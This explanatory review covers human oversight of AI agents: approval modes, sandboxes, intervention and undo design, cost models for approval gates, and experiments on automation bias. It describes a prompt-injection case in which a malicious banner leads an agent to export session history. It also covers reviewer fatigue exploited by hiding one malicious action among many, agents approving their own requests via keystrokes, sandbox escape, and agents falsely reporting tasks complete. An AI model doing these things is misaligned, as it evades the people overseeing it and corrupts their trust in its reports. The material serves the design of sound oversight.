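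Where the user states a rule can also matter. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions. If a user types "don't push" into the conversation, meaning that the agent should not upload its changes to the shared code, the classifier will block uploads. According to Anthropic, though, the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the rule may be lost if Claude Code removes that message when it shortens a long conversation. A user who has seen the agent obey the instruction for an hour has little reason to suspect that it could lapse. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule in the settings.

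Many agents store information between tasks, including preferences and characteristics they have inferred about the user. Users can inspect and edit this memory in Cursor and in Gumbo, a research system that builds a model of its user from their computer activity. If the refund agent has noted that "the clerk always approves refunds for late parcels", that note could influence hundreds of proposals without appearing in any of them. The clerk would probably find it only by looking at the memory.

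Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's memory is of little use if users can't easily find it. They want regulators to stop developers from burying it deep in a settings menu, for instance with a rule about how many clicks it takes to reach. They also note that memory may contain private information, which an attacker could trick the agent into revealing. Users could remove that risk by deleting the entry, but only if they know it exists.

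The last of the six patterns concerns sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Operator, for example, ran in a virtual browser, separate from the one on the user's computer. Feng and colleagues want the interface to show that the sandbox exists and whether it is intact, with information such as its age and any sign that activity has leaked out. Many of the systems they examined show that there is a sandbox, but few show its condition.

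They recommend that regulators begin with sandbox indicators. Developers have commercial reasons to show traces, which make a product easier to use, but less reason to show sandbox warnings, which are mostly bad news. Nobody has established what a sandbox indicator should measure, and testing whether an agent can break out may be dangerous. A poor indicator could show a broken sandbox as secure, which might be worse for users than having no indicator.

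On Linux, OpenAI's coding agent Codex displays a warning at startup if a component its sandbox needs is missing or cannot set up the isolation, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation. The warning helps with faulty installations, but it would not reveal that an agent had later escaped the sandbox.

### Undoing actions and handing back control

None of the six patterns is an undo function. Feng and colleagues mention rollback only as something designers must work out for interruptions and takeovers. In Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, reversibility has a more prominent place. Their paper reviews the literature on agents that operate browsers, desktops and other software, and identifies five mechanisms through which a person can oversee an agent as it runs:

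- **Plan preview:** the user sees the intended steps before consequential work begins.
- **Step confirmation:** the agent asks before a step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the normal scope of the task.
- **Interrupt, pause or takeover:** the user can step in while things are changing.
- **Action explanation:** the agent states why it considers a step appropriate.
- **Reversible-action preference:** the agent favours drafts, trial runs and recycle bins over final actions when the task allows it.

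A preference for reversible actions differs from an undo button because it influences which actions the agent chooses. If a shop's agent saves its emails as drafts, a clerk can delete a bad one before it reaches a customer. This only helps if she reads the drafts before sending them.

Chen and colleagues also rank forms of oversight from weakest to strongest: logging alone, checks after an action, plan preview, step confirmation, and approval of high-impact actions. The choice should depend on how much damage an action could do, not on how difficult the task is. Comparing the opening hours of forty restaurants is tedious but almost harmless, whereas a €5,000 transfer could do more damage and may take only two clicks.

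An example from Chen and colleagues shows why previewing an agent's plan may not be enough. A user asks an agent to download an invoice from a customer portal. A malicious banner on the site contains an instruction to export the full session history, and the agent has permission to upload files. A plan written before the agent opened the page would include only the invoice download, and the user would rightly approve it. Asking the user to confirm just before the upload could stop the theft, as could withholding the upload permission. Chen and colleagues organised existing work and did not test how well users oversee agents with these mechanisms.

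Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, focuses more on how an intervention ends. Some lorry drivers switch off their emergency brake assistant near motorway entrances, because joining cars can trigger needless braking, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it is back on. He defines an intervention as temporary, unlike an emergency stop, which shuts the system down, or a reconfiguration, which changes it permanently. A simple example of an intervention is using the knob on an office coffee machine to add water to one cup, which doesn't affect the next person's coffee.

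Herrmann derives requirements for an intervention interface from this. The controls must be easy to reach, and the user needs enough information to judge whether to intervene and what will happen if she does. She must be able to end the intervention quickly and undo its effects if necessary. Before, during and after an intervention, the interface must make clear to everyone affected whether the person or the system is in control. It should also document interventions, so that a team can notice when the same correction keeps recurring and change the system instead.

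In the shop, the clerk might handle all late-parcel refunds herself during a courier strike. Her colleagues would need to see that she had taken over, or some customers might get two refunds and others none. Resuming automatically is less clearly right for the refund agent than for a brake assistant. A driver is less protected while the brake assistant is off, but leaving the refund agent off for an extra day mainly causes delays. If the clerk took over because the agent was making mistakes, the mistakes would return when it resumed automatically.

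Herrmann considers letting the system end an intervention that might lead to danger. This could make sense for a car, but would be hard to justify for an agent that the overseer has stopped because she distrusts its judgement.

The requirements are based on general principles of interface design and Herrmann's own analysis, not on tests. He says he knows of no complete intervention interface, only individual features such as the party button on a heating system. He expects laboratory studies to be difficult because people intervene to deal with exceptional problems, which researchers cannot easily anticipate or reproduce.

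Design guidance for ordinary AI features included undo before today's agents existed. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* offers 18 guidelines for interaction between people and AI, with patterns for applying them to features that classify, recommend or edit, such as spam filters. Under the guideline "Support efficient correction", one pattern lets users undo automated actions or return to a previous state. Others let them edit any part of an output, switch an item between two categories, or correct a batch of related items at once. With batch correction, the clerk could fix forty orders that the agent had marked as refunded by mistake.

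Microsoft says undo is for cases where the AI has wrongly changed the user's input. That description fits an autocorrected word better than a refund that a shop has already paid.

Another of Microsoft's patterns, which may suit agents particularly well, is to occasionally remind users of a consequential choice they made and offer to undo it. If the clerk ticked "always allow refunds under €50" in March, the software could ask her in June whether she still wants this. Without a reminder, a permission she gave in a hurry might remain in force for years.

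### Approval modes and their defaults

Claude Code and Codex offer several modes that differ in what the agent can do without asking. Claude Code has six, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists roughly as follows:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in the working folder |
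| Plan | Read and explore; edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Most actions, with the classifier reviewing the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Actions that need no approval in Manual mode or that the user approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything; meant only for isolated machines |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as a preview, while Manual mode was still the default. Anthropic first made auto mode the default for subscribers on certain plans, and its documentation now lists it as the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or in the editor VS Code. Sessions still start in Manual mode for some users, such as organisations using the configuration for American health-privacy rules.

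In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It then allows most edits in the working folder and sends most other actions to the classifier for review. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deploying software to customers or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it withholds the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't manipulate the classifier directly. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval.

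This fallback brings in a person when the classifier may be too strict, but not when it is too lenient and lets a harmful action through. The user can still interrupt the agent, but has to notice the problem without being prompted. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Since auto mode is now the default, users have to recognise a sensitive operation in advance and either switch modes or write a rule that requires approval.

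Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default it can edit files and run commands in the working folder but has no network access. It asks the user before going beyond these limits. OpenAI's sandbox documentation claims that this reduces approval fatigue, because the user no longer has to confirm every low-risk command. The claim is plausible, but the page gives no measurements. The approach also depends on the user keeping anything valuable out of the working folder, or at least keeping a copy, since Codex can change files there without asking.

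Users can also hand the remaining decisions to a model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. According to the paper, users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and full access. The agent reviews only actions that would otherwise need approval, and if it times out or its check fails, the action does not run. According to OpenAI's documentation, approval requests go to the user by default. Codex's default is therefore to have a person decide at the sandbox boundary, while in Claude Code, a similar product, a model makes most of the corresponding decisions by default.

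Claude Code displays the current mode in a status bar, which partly meets Herrmann's requirement that users know who is in control. But some of its approval prompts combine two decisions. A user in Manual mode can choose "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the current command and also hands most later decisions to the classifier. The key combination that normally changes the mode will instead approve a plan if one is waiting. Anthropic documents this, but a user who has not read the documentation could approve a plan while trying to leave plan mode.

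Approval prompts also provide human oversight only if a person answers them. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts by the agent to send keystrokes to its own terminal window. An agent that could do this might be able to approve its own requests, and the log might then show them as approved by a human.

### What an inventory can and cannot establish

Feng and colleagues illustrate takeover with four systems. Like the known uses in a catalogue, these systems show that developers can build the pattern. An inventory can also reveal what developers neglect, such as sandbox status. It is weaker evidence of how common a pattern is, because the 22 systems are not a representative sample of the market.

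It also goes out of date quickly. ChatGPT agent, which illustrated several of the patterns, disappeared within about a year of the analysis, and Claude Code's default changed from asking a person to asking a model. Feng and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They want regulation even for patterns that developers already have reasons to offer, because a company could otherwise remove one for convenience or because users in a test preferred the product without it.

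A screenshot of a pause button doesn't show whether users press it in time. Users may leave the trace closed, never open the memory page, or choose the most permissive mode on the first day. Feng and colleagues recommend testing how interface rules affect users, since a well-meant requirement can backfire.

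## Formal and conceptual analyses of when oversight can work

Designers can settle some questions about oversight without watching anyone use a system. For example, if checking a refund costs more than the refund is worth, no screen design will make the check worthwhile. Designers can also calculate how many frauds a clerk would have to catch for an approval gate to be worth having, though not how many a real clerk would catch.

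### When to act, ask or wait

A system that is unsure what its user wants can act, ask first or do nothing. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a rule for choosing among them. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that she wanted this.

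A stands for opening the calendar, G for the user wanting it opened, and ¬ for "not". Horvitz assigns each of the four possible outcomes a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. The values below are invented.

| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.6 |
| LookOut waits | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1 |

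If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected utilities are:

- **Acting:** p·u(A,G) + (1−p)·u(A,¬G)
- **Waiting:** p·u(¬A,G) + (1−p)·u(¬A,¬G)

LookOut should act if acting has the higher expected utility. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The numerator is the harm of opening an unwanted calendar, and the denominator is that harm plus the benefit of opening a wanted one. With the values in the table, p* is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4, so LookOut should open the calendar if the chance that the user wants it is above 40%.

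Horvitz then adds the option of asking. Suppose a question is a small nuisance, with a utility of 0.9 whether or not the user wants the calendar. LookOut should then wait when p is below about 17%, act when p is above 75%, and ask when p is in between.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on another task. If that lowers u(A,¬G) to 0.2, the threshold for acting without asking rises from 75% to 87.5%, assuming a question is no more annoying than before. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse for her, so the system should act on weaker evidence. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly.

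Designers can also move the thresholds by making mistakes less harmful. When LookOut could not identify a definite day, it showed the most relevant week, and users could edit an appointment before saving it, so a wrong guess did little harm. The same reasoning supports drafts and rollback in AI agents. If an action is easy to undo, the agent can take it on weaker evidence, so a person has fewer questions to answer.

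*CATWAY* (2026) applies a similar two-threshold rule to robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Such rules depend on accurate probabilities. If LookOut estimated an 80% chance that readers wanted the calendar for emails where they wanted it only half the time, it would act when it should have asked.

The system must also follow the rule. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that chooses between acting and asking while a person chooses between trusting and overseeing it. In this model the person can't override an agent that has chosen to act, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask. The shop avoids this dependence if separate software decides which refunds need approval.

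In Horvitz's example, the user knows whether she wants her calendar, but a clerk reviewing a refund request may not know whether it is fraudulent. A calculation for an approval gate therefore has to allow for the clerk's mistakes.

### When an approval gate pays for itself

The following cost model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Suppose the shop sells $2,000 espresso machines to cafés in the United States, and its agent proposes refunds for machines that customers report as broken. The model has six quantities:

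| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a proposed refund is harmful, for example because the claim is fraudulent | 0.01 |
| d | Chance that the clerk catches a harmful refund | To be found |
| L | Loss from a harmful refund | $2,000 |
| c | Cost of one review | $2 |
| f | Chance that the clerk wrongly blocks a good refund | 0.05 |
| B | Benefit lost when she does, such as a café's future business | $40 |

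Review pays when

q·d·L > c + (1−q)·f·B

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, here $20 × d. The right side is the cost of the clerk's time plus the average cost of wrongly refusing honest customers, here $2 + 0.99 × 0.05 × $40, or $3.98. Review therefore pays only if d is above about 0.2, meaning the clerk must catch at least one fraud in five.

A clerk who catches 80% of frauds prevents an average loss of $16 per request, and the gate saves the shop a net $12.02 per request. If her attention falls until she catches only 10%, she prevents $2, and the gate loses the shop $1.98 per request. Over 1,000 requests, that drop in attention turns a gain of $12,020 into a loss of $1,980, even though the software is the same.

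This comparison holds c and f constant, which may be unfair to the inattentive clerk, because someone who clicks through requests also takes less time and refuses fewer honest customers. If c fell to $0.20 and f to 0.005, the gate would gain about $1.60 per request even with d at 0.1. It would then pay for itself while nine out of ten frauds still got through, so a gate can be worth its cost without controlling the risk.

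The same inequality can help decide which requests to hold. With d at 0.8, the clerk should see a $2,000 request if the chance of harm is above roughly 0.25%. With d at 0.1 and the original c and f, the threshold is about 2%. Some refunds are too small to be worth reviewing, even if the clerk would catch every fraud. A $15 refund with a 1% chance of fraud has an expected loss of 15 cents, and a review costs $2.

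*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a simpler, standard rule, which is to review a request when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss that review prevents. In the shop, this would mean reviewing every $2,000 refund with a chance of harm above 0.1%. The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every fault and never blocks a good request. Because a real clerk makes mistakes, the rule would send her some requests that are not worth her time.

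To use the fuller model, the shop needs estimates of d and f. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes that organisations record four outcomes when people check data extracted from financial documents: errors the reviewer corrects, errors she accepts, correct results she changes unnecessarily, and ambiguous cases she passes on. The first two would give the shop an estimate of d and the third an estimate of f. But the shop will know that the clerk accepted a fraud only if it later discovers the fraud, so its estimate of d will probably be too high.

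### What the cost model leaves out

The model treats d as fixed, but the gate may change it by sending the clerk too many requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, this reviewer would catch 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th request and 20% from the 65th on.

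Turan applied the simulation to 125 hand-labelled actions of the kind coding agents take, most of them hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. With the reviewer's capacity at 25, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and the particular numbers are weak evidence about real reviewers. But if attention does decline with use, each review leaves less of it for later ones, so a request may satisfy the inequality and still not be worth sending to the clerk.

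An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When Turan's system sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26%, no attack succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

The cost model also treats each refund separately, but an agent's mistakes can spread. If the refund agent records the wrong customer as refunded, it may later reject her genuine claim and send her an accusing email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows. Reviewing some actions can then be worthwhile even if each one, taken alone, does less harm than a review costs. In an example where the harm is a third of the cost of review, the best policy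 is to review about a fifth of actions, whereas it would be to review none if errors did not spread.

Another assumption is that people agree on which actions are harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. People may disagree less than these simulated reviewers, but a clerk and her manager could easily differ over whether a generous refund to a regular customer is a mistake, so the value of d depends on whose judgement the shop uses.

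The model also leaves out waiting time. *Habituation at the Gate* reports that decisions on agents' code took longer over time even as reviewers commented less. Its preferred explanation is that the code spent longer in the queue and less time under active review. A gate can therefore become both slower and less careful. The model also omits benefits beyond the individual request. For example, fraudsters may avoid a shop where a person checks claims, and a clerk who notices a recurring error can have the agent's instructions changed.

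### How much the result depends on the person

The clerk in the cost model can only block a refund or let it through, but some screens would let her change the amount or ask the agent for more evidence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies set-ups by how much the computation depends on the person. It uses the idea of an oracle machine from the theory of computation, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (here, the person) a question and continue with the answer.

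A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. Stopping the program does not count as an output. Chiodo and colleagues then distinguish three set-ups, which they illustrate with a route planner:

- **Trivial monitoring:** there are no real queries, and the person can only stop the process or let it finish. The planner presents one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
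- **Endpoint action:** there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. The planner presents several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one.
- **Involved interaction:** there is more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance. The driver says she wants to visit her sibling, the planner asks about her plans, and it may end up suggesting a train.

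In computability theory, the program in the first set-up computes a total function, so it answers every input without the person's help. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the problem into one question for the person and returns her answer. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can consult her repeatedly and use her answers in further steps.

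By these definitions, a clerk who can only approve or reject a refund is trivially monitoring the agent, because she cannot change what it proposes. Baum and Laux would place her in the loop, because the shop pays nothing without her approval. Adding an "edit amount" field to her screen would turn trivial monitoring into endpoint action but would not change how Baum and Laux classify her.

Calling the power to refuse "trivial" understates its value. If a fraudster asks for €900, a refusal may be all the shop needs, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone who can only stop a process may have a crucial safety role. Refusing can also take less skill than correcting. A clerk might recognise a fake photograph without knowing how much the customer should get. Chiodo and colleagues observe that the ten human-in-the-loop patterns in an earlier catalogue let people correct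 a system's work but not abort the task, so the person has to be as capable at the task as the AI.

Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, because the person can contribute her judgement and notice problems before the end, though they add that it is not better in every context. The formal analysis shows only that a person who answers more questions can lead the program to more results, some of which may be worse. The case for involved interaction therefore depends on people usually improving the outcome, which theorems about oracle machines cannot establish.

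People also differ from oracles in ways that matter to a designer. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to one choice among 2^20 options, or about a million, but a person who could answer the 20 questions could not use a list of a million options. A program may also display a question that looks important and discard the answer. The screen looks the same either way, so an auditor would have to test whether different answers change the result.

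### Failures and responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways these set-ups fail into five groups: the AI component, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Failures in several groups can combine, as in their example of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm system, which did not use AI, sent the message "fire" without an exact location to an employee on his third day in the job. A guard went to the attic of the wrong building, and staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the first detection. A more alert employee would still have had an incomplete message and a guard who didn't know the way.

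In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for about six seconds. The warning came too late for any operator to use, but one who was watching the road might have seen the pedestrian without it.

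Chiodo and colleagues classify the car as trivial monitoring, which fits their definitions poorly because they count uninvited interventions as answers to a query, and an operator who takes the wheel can steer the car somewhere else. Their classification scheme seems better suited to programs that return an answer than to machines that move continuously. They also chose cases in which oversight had failed, so the cases illustrate the five groups but can't show which set-up fails most often.

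The operator faced criminal liability, but Uber did not. Chiodo and colleagues object to making the operator a "scapegoat". They argue that courts should be cautious about holding her solely liable, because many failures come from things she does not control, such as a late warning or poor training. They make an exception for malicious or seriously negligent conduct, but even then they hold the designers responsible for building in safeguards against it.

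They also claim that a trade-off is unavoidable. The more a person and an AI system respond to each other, the more useful the person's contribution may be, but the harder it becomes to determine who caused a bad result. They mention British asbestos litigation as a possible model for such cases. When courts could not tell which of several employers had caused a worker's cancer, they made each employer pay in proportion to the worker's exposure while employed there.

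The trade-off seems real, but "unavoidable" is too strong, because good records can reduce the problem, though not remove it. Chiodo and colleagues equate predicting what a computation will do with explaining what it has done. A log can show that the clerk changed €240 to €120 and that the agent then offered a replacement part, even if nobody could have predicted either step. It is harder to establish what the agent would have done if she had left the amount alone, because a language model may respond differently when rerun.

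### The argument for judging in advance

An agent that acts continuously leaves people little time for involved interaction. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should therefore exercise more of their judgement before the agent acts. Their account expands Baum and Laux's idea of anticipatory correction.

Their example is an agent that manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. The professor could approve every action, but she would be making all the decisions herself and would have little reason to use the agent. If she instead reviewed patterns every week, she might discover a problem too late. For example, the agent might decline many requests from students because they arrived at short notice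 and clashed with earlier appointments. Each refusal would be reasonable, but together they would deprive the students of supervision before she could see the pattern.

Baum and colleagues conclude that overseeing single actions and overseeing patterns both reach structural limits with agents. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent's overall conduct should respect. They call the resulting document a "normative agenda" and give it four kinds of content. For the shop's refund agent, these might be:

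- **Purposes:** settle complaints quickly and fairly.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** never pay more than €100 without approval.
- **Considerations:** do not put customers at a disadvantage because they can't send a photograph.
- **Escalation triggers:** call the clerk if the agent rejects more than ten claims in a day.

The agent acts within this agenda. Afterwards the overseer reads the agent's record, looks for results she would not endorse, and revises the agenda before the next round. Baum and colleagues would keep approval gates and stop buttons alongside the agenda. The escalation triggers specify in advance when a person should step in during the work.

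An overseer can partly avoid the dilemma between single actions and patterns by reviewing only the few actions that could do serious damage, which would also be the better choice under the cost model. Some patterns also become visible early enough to repair the harm. If the professor looks at the list of declined meetings on Tuesday, she can still see the students on Thursday. But she can't get back an unpublished manuscript that the agent has sent to six people. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that build up from small actions and are hard to repair.

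Anticipatory oversight also relies on the overseer looking for patterns in the record to improve the agenda. The agenda makes this easier by giving her a standard to compare the record with, but it doesn't make the first occurrence of a new problem visible any earlier.

Like Chiodo and colleagues, Baum and colleagues separate responsibility from blame. The professor owes the neglected students an explanation even if she wrote the agenda carefully and could not have foreseen the problem. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse. If the agent fails to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider must also answer for that failure.

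### Cases nobody foresaw

The most serious objection to judging in advance is that nobody can write rules for a case they have not imagined. Suppose the shop tells its agent to reject claims for lost parcels if the courier's records show a delivery. One week, a fault at the courier marks every parcel as delivered when it leaves the depot. The agent rejects hundreds of honest claims, as instructed. A clerk handling them might become suspicious after the tenth, without having been told to watch for this.

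Baum and colleagues accept that complete rules are impossible. In their view, the same fact can be a reason for an action in one situation and against it in another. For example, the professor's agent may normally decline unexpected requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. They offer three ways to handle such cases, each with a weakness.

One approach is to give the agent reasons as well as rules, so that it can apply the rules to new situations. An agent that knew why the shop consults delivery records might question them when complaints surged. But this leaves the judgement to the system that needs oversight. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy ethical cases but struggled to pick out what mattered morally when the cases included a lot of irrelevant detail, as real correspondence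 tends to.

Another option is to have the agent call a person when it is uncertain or the situation is new. The courier's fault would probably not trigger this rule, because each claim looks like an ordinary dishonest one. A limit on the number of rejections would work better here, if someone had thought to set one.

The remaining option is to revise the agenda afterwards. Late correction is tolerable for the shop, which can apologise to the customers and pay them, but it would come too late for a leaked manuscript or a deleted archive.

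A strict default can reduce the problem. The agent may do only what the agenda explicitly permits and must ask about everything else. This catches unforeseen actions, such as an attempt to close a customer's account, but not permitted actions in unforeseen circumstances, as happened with the courier. It also sends more requests to a person whose attention may be limited. Experiments are needed to determine how well rules written by ordinary users cover the cases that matter.

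Baum and colleagues also warn that a well-kept agenda can create an "illusion of control", and that a person without enough time or support will fail to maintain it. They set three conditions for the technology. People must be able to express reasons in the agenda, compare the agent's conduct with it, and revise it knowing that the changes will reliably take effect. They doubt that existing agents meet these conditions, partly because Shapira and colleagues tested live agents and found that some reported a task as complete when it was not. They recommend postponing the deployment of any high-risk agent that needs anticipatory oversight but can't meet the conditions.

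## Experiments on people checking AI recommendations

Whether an approval gate is worth having depends on how many harmful refunds the clerk catches. Experiments can measure how often people catch an AI's mistakes because the researchers know which of its recommendations are wrong. Typically, a person sees a case and the AI's recommendation, such as an X-ray and a suggested diagnosis, and accepts or overrides the recommendation. The researchers count how often people override wrong recommendations and, ideally, how often they override correct ones.

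The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product look credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

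### Deciding first or waiting

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person thinks about the case. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist or pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice:

- **Decide first:** the person chooses an answer, then sees the AI's suggestion and may change her mind.
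- **Wait:** the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** the suggestion appears only if the person clicks a button.

The 199 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, but identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For comparison, some participants worked without AI and others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

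| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%, an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The three versions did not differ significantly. But participants who never saw the AI's suggestion did much better on the same meals.

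Across all meals, forcing functions made almost no difference. The averages imply that people using them found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals that the AI got right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. This gap may be due to chance, but it could also arise because people who question wrong suggestions question more of the right ones too. Suppose forcing functions had the same two effects on a clerk checking a refund agent that is wrong once in 100 requests. Over 1,000 requests, she would correct about two more of the agent's mistakes and make about 50 more of her own. That could still be worthwhile if the agent's mistakes cost far more than hers.

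Forcing functions also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 requests would add 100 minutes to the clerk's day. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but not significantly so. Participants who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A company that chooses the interface its users prefer could therefore get one that helps them catch fewer errors.

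Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing functions mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. The difference between them and other participants depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the rate at which they found the best overall replacement from 2% to 11%. The other participants improved from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively.

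Forcing functions may not work as well for other kinds of decision. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. One possible reason is that people can spot bread the AI missed by looking at the photograph again, but they can't check a prediction of a patient's future behaviour by rereading the file.

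### Explanations and evidence

Designers often add explanations to AI recommendations so that people can spot faulty reasoning. This only works if people read each explanation critically, which Buçinca and colleagues argue they rarely do. People may instead take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations did so only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task independently. In the shop, "the crack is visible at the lower left of the photograph" would help the clerk because she can look at that spot. "The customer's history suggests an honest claim" would not help much, since she would have to read the whole history to check it.

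A related approach is to show people the evidence without the AI's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people used an AI assistant to fact-check the output of AI systems. They relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a similar result from other research, in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources discouraged people from accepting incorrect ones.

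Adding the model's reasoning does not necessarily help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced doctors, but much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased, and including the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

An approval gate must eventually show the clerk the agent's conclusion, because she has to know what she is approving. The screen could show her the photograph, delivery record and earlier claims first, and then the proposed refund. This would combine the evidence-only display with deciding first, but neither experiment tested the combination on refunds or anything similar.

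### Displayed uncertainty

Showing people how confident the AI is could help them decide which recommendations to check. In the meal experiment, one group saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" whenever the AI was unsure. This group did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

A recent trial with doctors had a more encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. All assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with a traffic-light symbol and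 an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored their diagnostic reasoning, and the group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

Since the doctors saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't show which one helped. The score rates diagnostic reasoning, not the share of errors the doctors caught. The design also depends on the three other models detecting the errors, and they may detect a deliberately inserted error more easily than one they would make themselves. A green light beside a wrong diagnosis could make a doctor less careful than no light at all.

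### Selecting cases for a person

Software can also use its uncertainty to identify AI predictions that are likely to mislead a person, hide them, and ask her to judge those cases alone. This is called selective prediction. Researchers had usually evaluated it through simulations, which assume that people behave the same when a prediction is hidden as when there is no AI.

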